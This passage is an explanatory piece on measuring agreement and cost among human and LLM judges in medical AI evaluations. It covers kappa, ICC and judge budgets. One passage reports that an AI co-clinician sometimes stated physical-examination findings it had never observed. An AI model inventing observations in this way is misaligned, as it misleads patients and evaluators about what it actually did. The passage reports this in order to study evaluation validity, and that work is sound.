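The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. With three or more judges, researchers usually average it over every pair. In the chest-pain case, Judges A and B thought the advice on urgency was unsafe and Judge C thought it was safe, so one of the three pairs agreed.

Percent agreement depends heavily on the scale and on how much of it the judges use. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians scored AI tools for emergency triage on 13 qualities, each on a six-point scale. Their scores were identical 48.7 percent of the time and within one point of each other 88.8 percent of the time. On diagnostic accuracy, their scores were identical 25 percent of the time and within one point 77.5 percent of the time. Two people who each picked 4, 5 or 6 at random would also be within one point of each other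 78 percent of the time.

Kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *P* is the observed proportion of agreement and *C* is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa is negative when judges agree less often than they would by chance.

Statisticians calculate *C* in different ways. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, uses how often each judge gave each answer. If two judges each answer "yes" in 95 percent of cases, *C* is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Randolph's kappa instead uses the agreement expected if chance spread the answers evenly over the options. With two options, *C* is 0.5 and the formula becomes 2*P* − 1.

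### What AMIE's figures measure

Tu and colleagues used Randolph's kappa to measure agreement among the specialists who scored AMIE. They first converted each specialist's scores for a case into a yes or no answer on whether AMIE did at least as well as the physician. They then calculated kappa separately for each location and specialty and averaged the results. Kappa ranged from 0.51 to 0.91 across the 32 items, which implies agreement of about 76% to 96%.

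| Item | Randolph's kappa | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining information comprehensively | 0.91 | 95.5% |
| Showing empathy | 0.89 | 94.5% |
| Fostering a relationship | 0.88 | 94.0% |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| Appropriate management plan | 0.69 | 84.5% |
| Taking the past medical history | 0.66 | 83.0% |
| Appropriate advice on escalating care | 0.64 | 82.0% |
| Taking the medication history | 0.51 | 75.5% |

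A kappa of 0.88 therefore means that two specialists gave the same answer 94 percent of the time. If 95 percent of all their answers were "yes", a kappa that uses the observed frequencies would be (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, for the same answers, because it assumes more agreement by chance.

Both figures are useful. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, all three specialists say "yes" in 89, all three say "no" in two, and one of the three says "no" in the other nine. Overall, 95 percent of the answers are "yes", and two specialists picked at random agree 94 percent of the time. But when one specialist says "no", another specialist says "no" only 40 percent of the time. The 0.88 means that a different specialist would nearly always have reached the same verdict, which matters for the study's overall conclusion. The 0.37 means that specialists often disagreed about which cases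 were the exceptions, which would matter to a developer who wanted to study the consultations in which AMIE did worse.

Tu and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa because "no" was rare on several items. The choice is defensible, but their question was also easy to agree on. A tie counts in AMIE's favor, so a specialist who gave both AMIE and the physician a 3 is counted as agreeing with one who gave AMIE a 5 and the physician a 2. The kappas are therefore weak evidence that the specialists agreed on how good either consultation was.

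### When nearly every answer is the same

When most items get the same score, an ordinary kappa can fall to zero even if judges rarely disagree. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores on one measure of conversation quality 97 percent of the time, but kappa was −0.01. Over 90 percent of the conversations received the top score.

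In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians checked how a language model had labeled health questions. Their ratings were identical 83 to 87 percent of the time, but the kappas were only 0.00 to 0.18. *The Validity Gap* attributes this pattern to genuine consensus. That may be right, but if almost every label was reasonable, the ratings provide little evidence that both physicians would notice a bad one.

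Publishing several agreement statistics side by side is helpful. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked models' answers as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 89 percent of the answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 83 percent of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was slightly lower for the small model (0.62 versus 0.66). Only about 14 percent of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians could often agree just by expecting a wrong answer.

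Merging the points on a scale can also raise agreement. Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026), in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, had three clinicians score 267 replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, then counted 1 and 2 as inadequate and 3 to 5 as adequate. All three agreed 96 percent of the time. But an AI system had revised these replies to improve them, and their average score was 4.69. Three judges who each marked one reply in 75 as inadequate at random would also agree unanimously 96 percent of the time.

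Rahman and colleagues also report that at least two of the three clinicians agreed in every case, which is guaranteed when three judges choose between two categories.

### The diabetes-counseling study

Kappa in its basic form counts a difference of one point on a scale as seriously as a difference of four. For scores, researchers therefore often prefer the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It divides the variance of the scores, *V*, into real differences between conversations, differences in how strict the judges are, and everything else, which counts as error:

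ICC = *V*(conversations) / (*V*(conversations) + *V*(judges) + *V*(error))

This version measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency and leaves out *V*(judges), so it stays high when one judge is always a point stricter than another.

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, used the version for absolute agreement. Six senior diabetes specialists in the United Kingdom and a system built on GPT-5.1 answered the same patients' questions about glucose monitor readings. Three of the specialists then scored each of the 288 answers on six qualities. They didn't know who had written an answer and never scored their own.

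For overall quality, the ICC was 0.272 for a single specialist, so only about 27 percent of the variance in scores came from differences between the answers. The average of three specialists' scores was more reliable, with an ICC of 0.529.

The size of this rise follows from what averaging does. It leaves the real differences between answers alone but divides the rest of the variance by the number of judges, *k*, if the judges' errors are independent. Call the ICC for one judge *r* and set the total variance to 1. The real differences then contribute *r* and everything else contributes 1 − *r*, so the reliability of the average is

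*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which also gives the reliability of an examination with several stations. With three judges and an *r* of 0.272, it gives 0.816 / 1.544, or 0.53, as Guo and colleagues found. Solving for *k* shows how many judges a study needs for a reliability of 0.8:

*k* = 0.8(1 − *r*) / (0.2*r*) = 4 × 0.728 / 0.272 ≈ 10.7

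Each answer would need about 11 specialists.

| Quality | ICC for one specialist | ICC for the average of three | Specialists needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |
| Overall quality | 0.272 | 0.529 | 11 |
| Clarity | 0.214 | 0.449 | 15 |
| Following guidelines | 0.102 | 0.254 | 36 |
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |

Study teams hire specialists mainly to judge clinical accuracy, but these specialists agreed less on accuracy than on anything else they rated. This may be partly because most of the answers were accurate. About 90 percent of ratings raised no safety concern. When conversations hardly differ, even small disagreements between judges lower the ICC, much as rare answers lower kappa.

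Even the ICC of 0.272 may overstate the judges' agreement. Much of that agreement comes from the gap between the AI's answers, which scored 4.37 on average, and the specialists' answers, which scored 3.58. Among the AI's answers alone the ICC was 0.154, and among the specialists' answers it was 0.045. The judges also correctly identified the source in 80.7 percent of their ratings, so some of their agreement may have come from recognizing the AI's style and reacting to it in the same way.

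The low ICC does not overturn the study's main result. The AI led by an estimated 0.78 points, and the margin of error is narrow (0.69 to 0.87) because each side's average included 432 ratings, so random errors mostly cancelled out. The low ICC is a reason not to trust one specialist's score for one answer. Averaging would not remove a preference that all six specialists shared, such as a liking for longer replies. The AI's answers averaged 211 words and the specialists' 73, although Guo and colleagues found no evidence that length explained the gap in overall quality.

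AMIE's 0.88 and this 0.27 don't mean that AMIE's judges agreed three times as well. The AI's answer scored higher than the specialist's in most of the diabetes study's 144 pairs, so if Guo and colleagues had asked only whether the AI did at least as well, their judges might have had a high Randolph's kappa too.

Agreement on scores can also be considerably better than this. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the ICC for the overall score was 0.57 for one judge and 0.73 for the average of two, again as the formula predicts. The judges agreed more on how the consultations ranked than on their exact scores. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions, physicians instead gave most conversations a 4 or 5, so they agreed on the general standard but couldn't reliably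 say which conversations were better.

### Whether the credential helps

Medical schools have compared scores from simulated patients with scores from physicians and other faculty.

| Study | What they scored | Simulated patients' average | Faculty's average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLaughlin and colleagues | Physical examination, at different stations | 90.4% | 82.2% | 0.4 |
| *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty* | Communication, at the same stations | 65.2 | 49.2 (specialists), 53.7 (others) | 0.84–0.85 |
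| Mahmoud | Whole consultation, at the same stations | 77.7% | 77% | 0.53 |

McLaughlin, Gregor and colleagues (2006), in *Can standardized patients replace physicians as OSCE examiners?*, made the best case for physician examiners. Fifty-two Canadian students each went through six stations scored by a physician and two scored by the simulated patient. Each extra percentage point from the physicians predicted a score 0.88 points higher on a later written examination, but the simulated patients' scores did not predict performance on it. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the simulated patients couldn't distinguish deep understanding from surface knowledge.

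However, an average over six stations is more reliable than an average over two, so the physicians' scores would probably have predicted the written result better even if both groups had judged equally well. The stations also differed, since the simulated patients scored only examinations of the knee and the spleen, which may have been easier.

*Agreement between simulated patients and faculty* makes a fairer comparison, because everyone scored the same performances. The simulated patients were more lenient than the faculty but ranked the trainees in nearly the same order. On communication, the specialists' scores correlated equally well with those of other faculty and those of the simulated patients, at 0.84 in both cases. The study also reports ICCs above 0.9, but these must exclude differences in leniency, since the average scores were as much as 16 points apart. They are about what the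 Spearman-Brown formula gives for the average of two judges whose scores correlate at 0.84.

Mahmoud found the reverse in Riyadh, where simulated patients and physicians gave almost identical average scores but agreed only moderately about which students were better. A school that compared only the averages would have thought the two groups interchangeable in Riyadh and incompatible in the communication study. A difference in leniency is serious when setting a pass mark, but agreement on the ranking matters more when choosing the better of two AI systems.

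Even experts with strong credentials can disagree with each other. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI called fair. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if the experts rated half of the replies desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they rated 80 percent desirable.

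OpenAI had chosen difficult cases, which probably lowered agreement. Its experts also found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. If the experts' errors fell equally on both models, they would have made this difference look smaller than it was, so disagreement between experts doesn't explain the improvement.

Agreement between experts can depend as much on what they judge as on who they are. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how much replies soothed, reframed and endorsed, with kappas of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 respectively. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four board-certified physicians with an average of almost 12 years' experience rated health summaries. Their ICC was 0.653 for whether a summary was relevant and −0.088 for whether it was justifiable. The paper attributes the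 negative figure to physicians' individual standards for clinical reasoning. Another possibility is that the physicians didn't know what "justifiable" meant.

### Careless errors and professional disagreement

Judges can differ because one made a mistake or because they hold different professional opinions. In the chest-pain case, Judge C probably overlooked the missing question about pain at rest, but may have believed that the advice on urgency was safe. If Judge C reread the transcript, they would probably change the history score but might not change their opinion on safety.

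A study team can distinguish real disagreement between judges from inconsistent scoring by having the judges rescore some transcripts a few weeks later. A judge who gives the same unusual score both times probably means it.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) interviewed their judges to find out why they disagreed. The judges were three psychiatrists who scored 360 AI replies to mental health messages on eight qualities. They had trained together for 90 minutes and used a scale with detailed descriptions for each quality, but the single-judge ICC still ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

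The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI. One gave high scores only when the reply reminded users that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92 percent of replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that this more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2. The average score for those 163 replies is 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's opinion.

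The judges disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Scores for these replies differed from their average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The gap is small, but agreement in these dangerous cases matters most for a safety test.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle rather than simply making errors. The interviews support this well for one quality, the limits of an AI, but the evidence is weaker for the others because no psychiatrist scored the same reply twice. Jafari and colleagues also describe a 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another. If the psychiatrists were also confused about which end of the scale meant harmful, some of their disagreement about harm came from misreading the scale.

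Training mainly reduces errors, because judges learn what each item means and what they tend to overlook. Tu and colleagues revised their instructions until clinicians in the United States, India and the United Kingdom scored sample dialogues similarly. VERA-MH's clinicians agreed more closely after its team revised the rubric and trained new raters. Training can also hide professional disagreement if judges learn which answer the trainer prefers. A study team can reasonably impose a rule, such as requiring every reply to mention that it comes from an AI, but it should publish the rule. Close agreement would be evidence that the judges followed the rule, which psychiatrists elsewhere might still reject.

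Anchored scales, which describe what earns each score, also help most with errors. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's AI co-clinician, a medical system that works by video, with physicians and with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. Ten medical residents played the patients and scored each consultation immediately afterwards. In ten of the 20 scenarios, a second resident repeated all the consultations, so the researchers could check whether both residents ranked the physician and the two AI systems in the same order. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 if the rankings match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

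| What the residents scored | Type of scale | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the case | Case-specific items with anchors, 0–2 | 0.915 |
| History-taking | Case-specific items with anchors, 0–2 | 0.878 |
| Triage | Case-specific items with anchors, 0–2 | 0.545 |
| Asking about family history | General rating, 1–5 | 0.862 |
| Empathy | General rating, 1–5 | 0.438 |
| Explaining clearly | General rating, 1–5 | 0.144 |
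| Addressing the patient's concerns | General rating, 1–5 | −0.063 |

Shah and colleagues think the case-specific items did better because they were narrower and had anchors tied to behavior. But the general rating for family history also did very well, probably because a resident can easily tell whether the doctor asked about it. The case-specific scores also combine several items, which evens out errors as averaging over judges does.

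Anchors can't resolve a conflict of values. If the psychiatrists' scale had reserved a 5 for replies that mention they come from an AI, their scores would have been closer, but the psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether a good reply has to mention this.

In adjudication, the judges discuss a disputed score or a senior colleague settles it. This works well when the dispute comes from an error, because someone can check the transcript or a guideline. In the diabetes study, 15 of the 23 written comments about safety concerned whether patients met the National Health Service's weight criteria for GLP-1 drugs. An adjudicator could look up those criteria. When the dispute is a matter of opinion, the adjudicator chooses one opinion, and the final score looks more certain than it is.

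Medians and majority votes hide dissent too. A study team should therefore publish the level of agreement before adjudication, as *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* does, and the number of judges who objected on safety grounds. For the delivery driver, "two of three physicians thought the advice unsafe" is more informative than a combined score of "No".

### Scenarios, simulators, judges and error

If a study team repeated an entire evaluation with new scenarios, actors and judges, the system's average score would change for several reasons. Because of case specificity, the system would do better on some scenarios than on others. Some actors volunteer more, and some judges are stricter. What remains is error, which includes a judge's lapses and chance differences in how a conversation develops. If these sources act independently, the variance of the average is

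*V*(scenarios)/*n*(scenarios) + *V*(actors)/*n*(actors) + *V*(judges)/*n*(judges) + *V*(error)/*n*(scores)

where each *n* is the number of different scenarios, actors, judges or scores. Suppose that on a five-point scale the four variances are 0.30, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.45. These numbers are invented, but they show how the design affects the result. In each row of the table, ten actors play the patients and three judges score each transcript.

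| Design | From scenarios | From actors | From judges | From error | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, the same 3 judges throughout | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0015 | 0.25 points |
| 200 scenarios, the same 3 judges throughout | 0.0015 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0008 | 0.25 points |
| 100 scenarios, a pool of 30 judges | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.14 points |

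Doubling the number of scenarios hardly reduces the standard error, because the same three judges' strictness affects every score. Dividing the same 300 scorings among 30 judges nearly halves it. Tu and colleagues' pool of 33 specialists had this advantage, while Jafari and colleagues' averages depended heavily on which three psychiatrists took part.

Differences in how strict judges are mostly cancel out when the same judges score two systems, but differences in taste remain. One judge may like long, organized replies much more than another does, and adding scenarios won't correct for this if the judges stay the same.

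A study has to vary each source of variation in scores separately to measure its size. Having several judges score the same transcript shows how much scores depend on the judge. If two actors play the same scenario and the same judges score both conversations, the difference in scores reflects the actors and chance differences in how the conversations went. Shah and colleagues could not separate these sources because both the actor and the judge changed whenever another resident repeated a scenario. Their analysis did adjust for difficult scenarios and for residents who scored harshly.

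### Why reliable scores can still be wrong

Unreliable scores can't be very valid, because in theory a score's correlation with an outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. In the diabetes study, the average of three specialists' scores had a reliability of 0.529, so its correlation with, for example, how well patients understood the answers could be no higher than about 0.73.

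High reliability does not prove validity, though. Judges could agree perfectly on how many questions a system asked the delivery driver and give it full marks for thoroughness, even if it never asked about pain at rest.

In Shah and colleagues' study, the general ratings alone would also have given fairly consistent scores but underestimated the danger. The residents gave AI co-clinician 82 percent for its management plans and gave the physicians 90 percent, and this rating was fairly reproducible, with a tau of 0.64. The gap was much wider on the case-specific items. The system scored 69 percent for treatment steps, compared with the physicians' 88 percent, and 67 percent for detecting danger signs, compared with 87 percent. In the depression scenario, for example, it did not screen properly for self-harm.

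Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. AI co-clinician sometimes reported findings from a physical examination that it had never observed. If several judges read its confident summary without checking the video, they might all wrongly give it credit and so agree closely.

Testing validity requires evidence from outside the panel. McLaughlin and colleagues used a written examination, which measures knowledge better than it measures care. Tu and colleagues suggest that future studies of history-taking could look at complaints, costs and the effectiveness of care in real settings, but they warn that randomizing patients between approaches may be difficult.

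## What each design costs

A larger pool of judges, a second opinion on each transcript and a check against outside evidence all make an evaluation more trustworthy but also more expensive. At current pay rates, the actors and specialists for a study the size of Tu and colleagues' would cost about $37,000. Using AI models in both roles would cost a few hundred dollars, plus the cost of showing that the models' scores can be trusted.

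Those figures cover only the conversations and the scoring. A study team also has to write scenarios, train actors and judges, and get everyone online at the right time. Medical schools have been paying for that work the longest.

### What medical examinations cost

*How high are the personnel costs for OSCE?* (Rau, Fegert and Liebhardt) reports the staff costs of a neurology examination at the University of Ulm in the winter of 2009–10. The 145 students spent four minutes at each of four stations. Staff costs came to €12,468, or about €86 per student.

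| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | €6,541 | 52% |
| Planning and supervision | €3,340 | 27% |
| Simulated patients, including training | €1,485 | 12% |
| Student assistants | €946 | 8% |
| Administration | €156 | 1% |

The examiners cost more than four times as much as the simulated patients. About half of the examiners' cost was for two hours of meetings before the examination and two hours after it.

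Coaching the people who play the patients can take little time. In *Cost-effectiveness of peer role play and standardized patients in undergraduate communication training*, standardized patients needed five hours of coaching for 81 hours of performing. When students played patients for each other in the training sessions instead, total staff time fell from 172 hours to 112.

Estimates for whole examinations vary widely. *Guidelines for estimating the real cost of an objective structured clinical examination* (1993) estimates 496 to 870 Canadian dollars per student for a first-time OSCE. Carpenter (1995), in *Cost Analysis of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations*, found published figures from $21 to over $1,000, partly because researchers disagreed about which expenses to count. The Ulm figure is low partly because it leaves out most materials and covers only four stations, while Rau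 and colleagues cite a recommendation of 10 to 14 stations.

The cost per visit also depends on the size of the project. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews* reviews projects that sent standardized patients to clinics. A visit cost $60 to $150 in an Indian project with about 8,000 visits, but $900 to $1,000 in a South African one with about 400. Local prices and accounting explain some of that gap, but a small project also has fewer visits over which to spread its setup costs. Tu and colleagues' study, with 318 consultations, is much closer in size to the South African project.

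Candidates paid the costs of Step 2 Clinical Skills, the US licensing examination. According to Tsichlis and colleagues, the fee started at $975 and rose to $1,300 for US graduates and $1,600 for foreign graduates by 2020. Students who petitioned against the examination put their yearly spending on fees and travel at $36 million, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Tsichlis and colleagues also cite an estimate that it cost over $1.1 million to identify one US student who failed more than once. Dividing the yearly spending by that estimate gives about 33 such students a year. But the estimate doesn't account for students who failed once and then improved, or those who practiced harder because they had to take the examination.

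### What experts and models cost now

Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, offers physicians $115 to $150 an hour for work that includes grading a model's diagnostic reasoning, according to *Physician (Generalist) is no longer accepting applications*. Despite its title, that page now advertises a standing pool. *Physician is no longer accepting applications* lists rates of $60 to $180 across the health professions, and *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* lists $50 to $60 for research work that requires no medical training. Fortune (2026) reported an average of $86 across all of Mercor's experts. These are the amounts the experts receive, and Mercor's clients presumably pay more.

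Model calls are far cheaper, though their price depends on the model and on how much text it has to read.

| Automated work | Approximate cost per conversation |
|---|---|
| VERA-MH: simulated user, chatbot and two LLM judges | $1.10 |
| *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*: simulated user, large model and one LLM judge, five turns | $0.11–0.20 |
| *AttuneBench*: one model answers questions about an existing conversation | $0.04–1.62 |
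| *TherapyGym*: one LLM judge reads ten turns | $0.03 |
| *MedMT-Bench*: one LLM judge reads only the last reply | $0.002 |

The figure in the first row is the $220 that Belli and colleagues estimate for testing one chatbot, divided by 200 conversations. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the simulated user accounted for 67 percent of the cost and the judge for 4 percent. The simulator ran on an expensive model and reread the conversation so far at every turn, while a cheaper judge read it once. Rereading makes the simulator's cost grow faster than the conversation, so doubling the length can almost quadruple that cost.

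By contrast, the judge accounted for about $576 of a $700 training run in *TherapyGym* (2026), which used automated patients and judges to train a therapy chatbot. The judge's share was high because it scored nearly 18,000 dialogues and the patient simulator ran on inexpensive hardware. The judge in *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test of long medical conversations, cost even less because it compared one reply with a prepared list of points. Lubrano and colleagues gave every model the same task, about 26 calls for a five-turn conversation, so their fortyfold range in cost comes mainly from differences in developers' prices.

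Human time can be the largest cost even in a heavily automated project, as it was in the mental-health evaluation described in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026). That project made about 125,000 model calls and took 218 hours of human evaluation, including writing a manual and training reviewers. The team later dropped one reviewer because that person's agreement had worsened. At Mercor's average rate, 218 hours would cost about $18,700.

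Writing scenarios also takes experts' time. For *MedMT-Bench*, experts needed an average of 250 minutes to write each test conversation themselves. Starting from AI-written material reduced this to 70 minutes, and adding automated checks reduced it to 45. A scenario pack is probably quicker to write because the simulator improvises most of the dialogue.

Adapting existing cases can save work too, although translation alone isn't enough. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 health consultations and their rubrics for Japan. A language model drafted the changes, and specialists had to rewrite only 4.4 percent of the criteria from scratch. Scoring models with a plain machine translation instead changed 17.7 percent of the verdicts on the modified criteria, compared with 7.3 percent from repeating the grading.

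### A budget for a study the size of AMIE's

The 318 consultations in the study by Tu and colleagues took up to 106 hours of the actors' time and required 954 specialist reviews. If each review took 15 minutes, the specialists spent about 239 hours on them.

The 15 minutes is an assumption and may be too low. The VERA-MH validation study capped conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardize the clinicians' rating time. At 240 words a minute, reading 4,000 words takes about 17 minutes, before any scoring. AMIE's specialists also had a scenario pack to consult and 32 items to complete.

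The budget below uses hourly rates of $132.50 for physicians, the midpoint of Mercor's range, and $55 for actors. The actor rate is the midpoint for Mercor's non-medical work, a reasonable stand-in for an actor's wage. The budget excludes the primary care physicians AMIE was compared with.

| Version | Conversations | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split: actors, three specialists per consultation | $5,800 | $31,600 | $37,400 |
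| Split: actors, one specialist per consultation | $5,800 | $10,500 | $16,400 |
| Combined: one physician plays and scores each consultation | $14,000 | $10,500 | $24,600 |
| Combined: three physicians each play and score every case | $42,100 | $31,600 | $73,700 |
| Combined: actors play and score | $5,800 | $4,400 | $10,200 |
| AI simulator, three specialists | Up to $350 | $31,600 | $32,000 |
| Actors, three LLM judges | $5,800 | $30 | $5,900 |
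| AI simulator, two LLM judges | Included in total | Included in total | $350 |

With one expert score per consultation, a split design costs about $8,200 less than having physicians play the patients, because actors cost less per hour. With three scores, the gap grows to $36,300, because each physician who plays the patient needs a separate conversation. Actors could also give a participant's view by spending five minutes on a questionnaire after every chat, which would add only about $1,500 to the split design.

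Replacing the actors with AI saves only about $5,500, while replacing the specialists saves about $31,600 but removes the professional opinion the team hired them for. The main split design would cost $26,900 if each review took 10 minutes and $69,000 if each took 30 minutes.

Preparation could more than double the price. Training all 33 of Tu and colleagues' specialists for four hours each, the length of the Ulm examiners' meetings, would cost about $17,500, compared with $1,600 for training three. A large pool of judges therefore reduces the influence of any one judge's strictness but costs more to train. In Ulm, planning, assistants and administration added about 55 cents for every euro spent on examiners and simulated patients. The same proportion here would add about $30,000. Writing 159 scenarios at 45 minutes each would add another $15,800.

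The total is then about $100,000, or a little over $300 per consultation, which is between the Indian and South African figures for clinic visits. At 250 minutes per scenario, writing the scenarios alone would cost $87,800. But every design needs scenarios, and later studies can reuse them as long as they stay secret.

An automated pipeline also costs money to set up, because experts have to check the judge. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations. At 15 minutes a rating and the same hourly rate, those 270 ratings would cost about $8,900.

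If a developer tests 12 versions of a system in a year, the split design would cost about $449,000 for conversations and scoring. The automated pipeline would cost about $13,100 if one validation were enough, or $111,500, about a quarter of the split design's cost, if clinicians had to validate the judge again for every version. The higher figure is safer to plan for because VERA-MH's judges agreed with clinicians less about one chatbot than another.

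### How many judges each conversation needs

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between more judges per conversation and more conversations. Let *m* be the number of judges per conversation and *n* the number of conversations, each with a different scenario. If each conversation has different judges, the variance of the system's average score is

(*V*(scenarios) + *V*(judges)/*m*) / *n*

Here *V*(judges) covers everything that makes two judges score the same conversation differently, including error. If a conversation costs *c* and a review costs *r*, a budget *B* pays for *n* = *B* / (*c* + *mr*) conversations. Substituting this for *n* gives a variance of

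(*V*(scenarios) + *V*(judges)/*m*) × (*c* + *mr*) / *B*

When the product is multiplied out, only two terms depend on *m*. The term *mr* × *V*(scenarios) rises as *m* increases, because money spent on judges is not available for new scenarios. The term *c* × *V*(judges)/*m* falls, because disagreements average out. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

*m* = √((*c*/*r*) × (*V*(judges)/*V*(scenarios)))

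In the diabetes-counseling study, the reliability of one specialist's score was 0.272, so *V*(judges)/*V*(scenarios) is 0.728/0.272, or about 2.7. If a conversation costs as much as a review, the best *m* is √2.7, or about 1.6. Two judges are then slightly better than one, but adding a third would raise the standard error by about 4 percent, because the same budget would cover fewer scenarios.

The answer depends on how much it costs to add a conversation. The next table uses the same reliability and the budget's price of about $33 per review.

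| What a new conversation requires | Cost | Best number of judges, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| AI simulator, existing scenario | $1 | 0.3, so one |
| Actor, existing scenario | $18 | 1.2 |
| Actor, and a scenario that takes 45 minutes to write | $118 | 3.1 |
| Actor, and a scenario that takes 250 minutes to write | $570 | 6.8 |

A team that already has plenty of scenarios should usually spend its money on using more of them rather than on more judges. Three judges per consultation make sense when each new scenario takes an expert most of an hour to write. Choosing the best number of judges can make little difference, though. If scenarios were already available, Tu and colleagues' $37,400 would pay for about 727 consultations with one judge each instead of 318 with three, but the standard error would fall by only about 8 percent.

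The formula is for estimating an average. A team that wants to know whether one particular conversation was dangerous needs several opinions on it. Measuring agreement between judges also requires at least two judges on some of the transcripts. Giving a second judge a random fifth of them would allow a rough estimate of agreement and add 20 percent to the scoring cost of a single-judge study.

### Using experts to correct an LLM judge

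A mixed design has an LLM judge score every conversation and experts score a random sample. The sample shows how far the LLM judge's scores are from the experts', and the team adjusts the overall result by that amount. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of uses in AI evaluation. The basic estimate is

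LLM judge's average over all conversations + average of (expert score − LLM score) over the sample

Suppose an LLM judge labels 90 percent of 1,000 conversations safe. Experts then review a random 100 of them and label 80 safe, while the LLM judge had labeled 91 of the same 100 safe. The experts' rate is 11 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 conversations is 90 − 11, or 79 percent.

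The experts' sample alone would have given 80 percent, so the LLM scores are there to improve precision. With 100 expert scores alone, the standard error is 4 points. Suppose the LLM judge labeled 12 conversations safe that the experts labeled unsafe, and labeled one unsafe that they labeled safe. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 3.5 points, the same as if the experts had read about 130 conversations. That saves about 30 reviews, or roughly $1,000.

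A better judge would replace more expert reviews. If it had disagreed with the experts on only four of the 100 conversations, each time by being too lenient, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the 100 expert reviews would give the same precision as over 300 without the judge. A judge that scores every conversation exactly half a point too high on a five-point scale does no harm, because the correction removes the error completely, but unpredictable errors limit how many reviews the judge can replace. PPI++, a later version of the method, gives the LLM scores less weight when they predict the experts' scores poorly.

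The correction requires experts to score a random sample of conversations, not just those the LLM judge flagged. It treats the experts' scores as the truth, so it doesn't remove their errors. If one expert scores each conversation, the corrected result estimates the average score such experts would give, including any bias they share.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler method that uses the automatic scores to choose which conversations the experts read. Suppose an LLM judge flags 50 of 1,000 conversations. Experts read all 50, along with 50 chosen at random from the other 950, and find 40 unsafe conversations in the first group and two in the second. Each unflagged conversation in the sample represents 19, so the estimated number of unsafe conversations is 40 + 2 × 19, or 78. Reading 100 conversations chosen at random from the full set would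 give an estimate about as precise, but the experts would find only about eight unsafe conversations instead of 42, so the developer would have far fewer faults to study.

A team can easily buy too few expert scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) examines a case with 1,000 cheap scores from a judge and only 50 expensive reference scores for correcting the judge's errors. About 90 percent of the uncertainty came from the correction, and the best share of reference scores would have been about 17 percent instead of 5. Under the paper's rule, the correction's share of the uncertainty should equal its share of the budget. Testing more systems with the same correction justifies buying more reference scores because the expense is spread across them, provided the judge makes similar errors about all of the systems.

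Adding LLM judges is a poor substitute for adding expert scores. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites research in which a large panel had only a few effective votes because the judges' errors were correlated. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then *k* judges are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 32 judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

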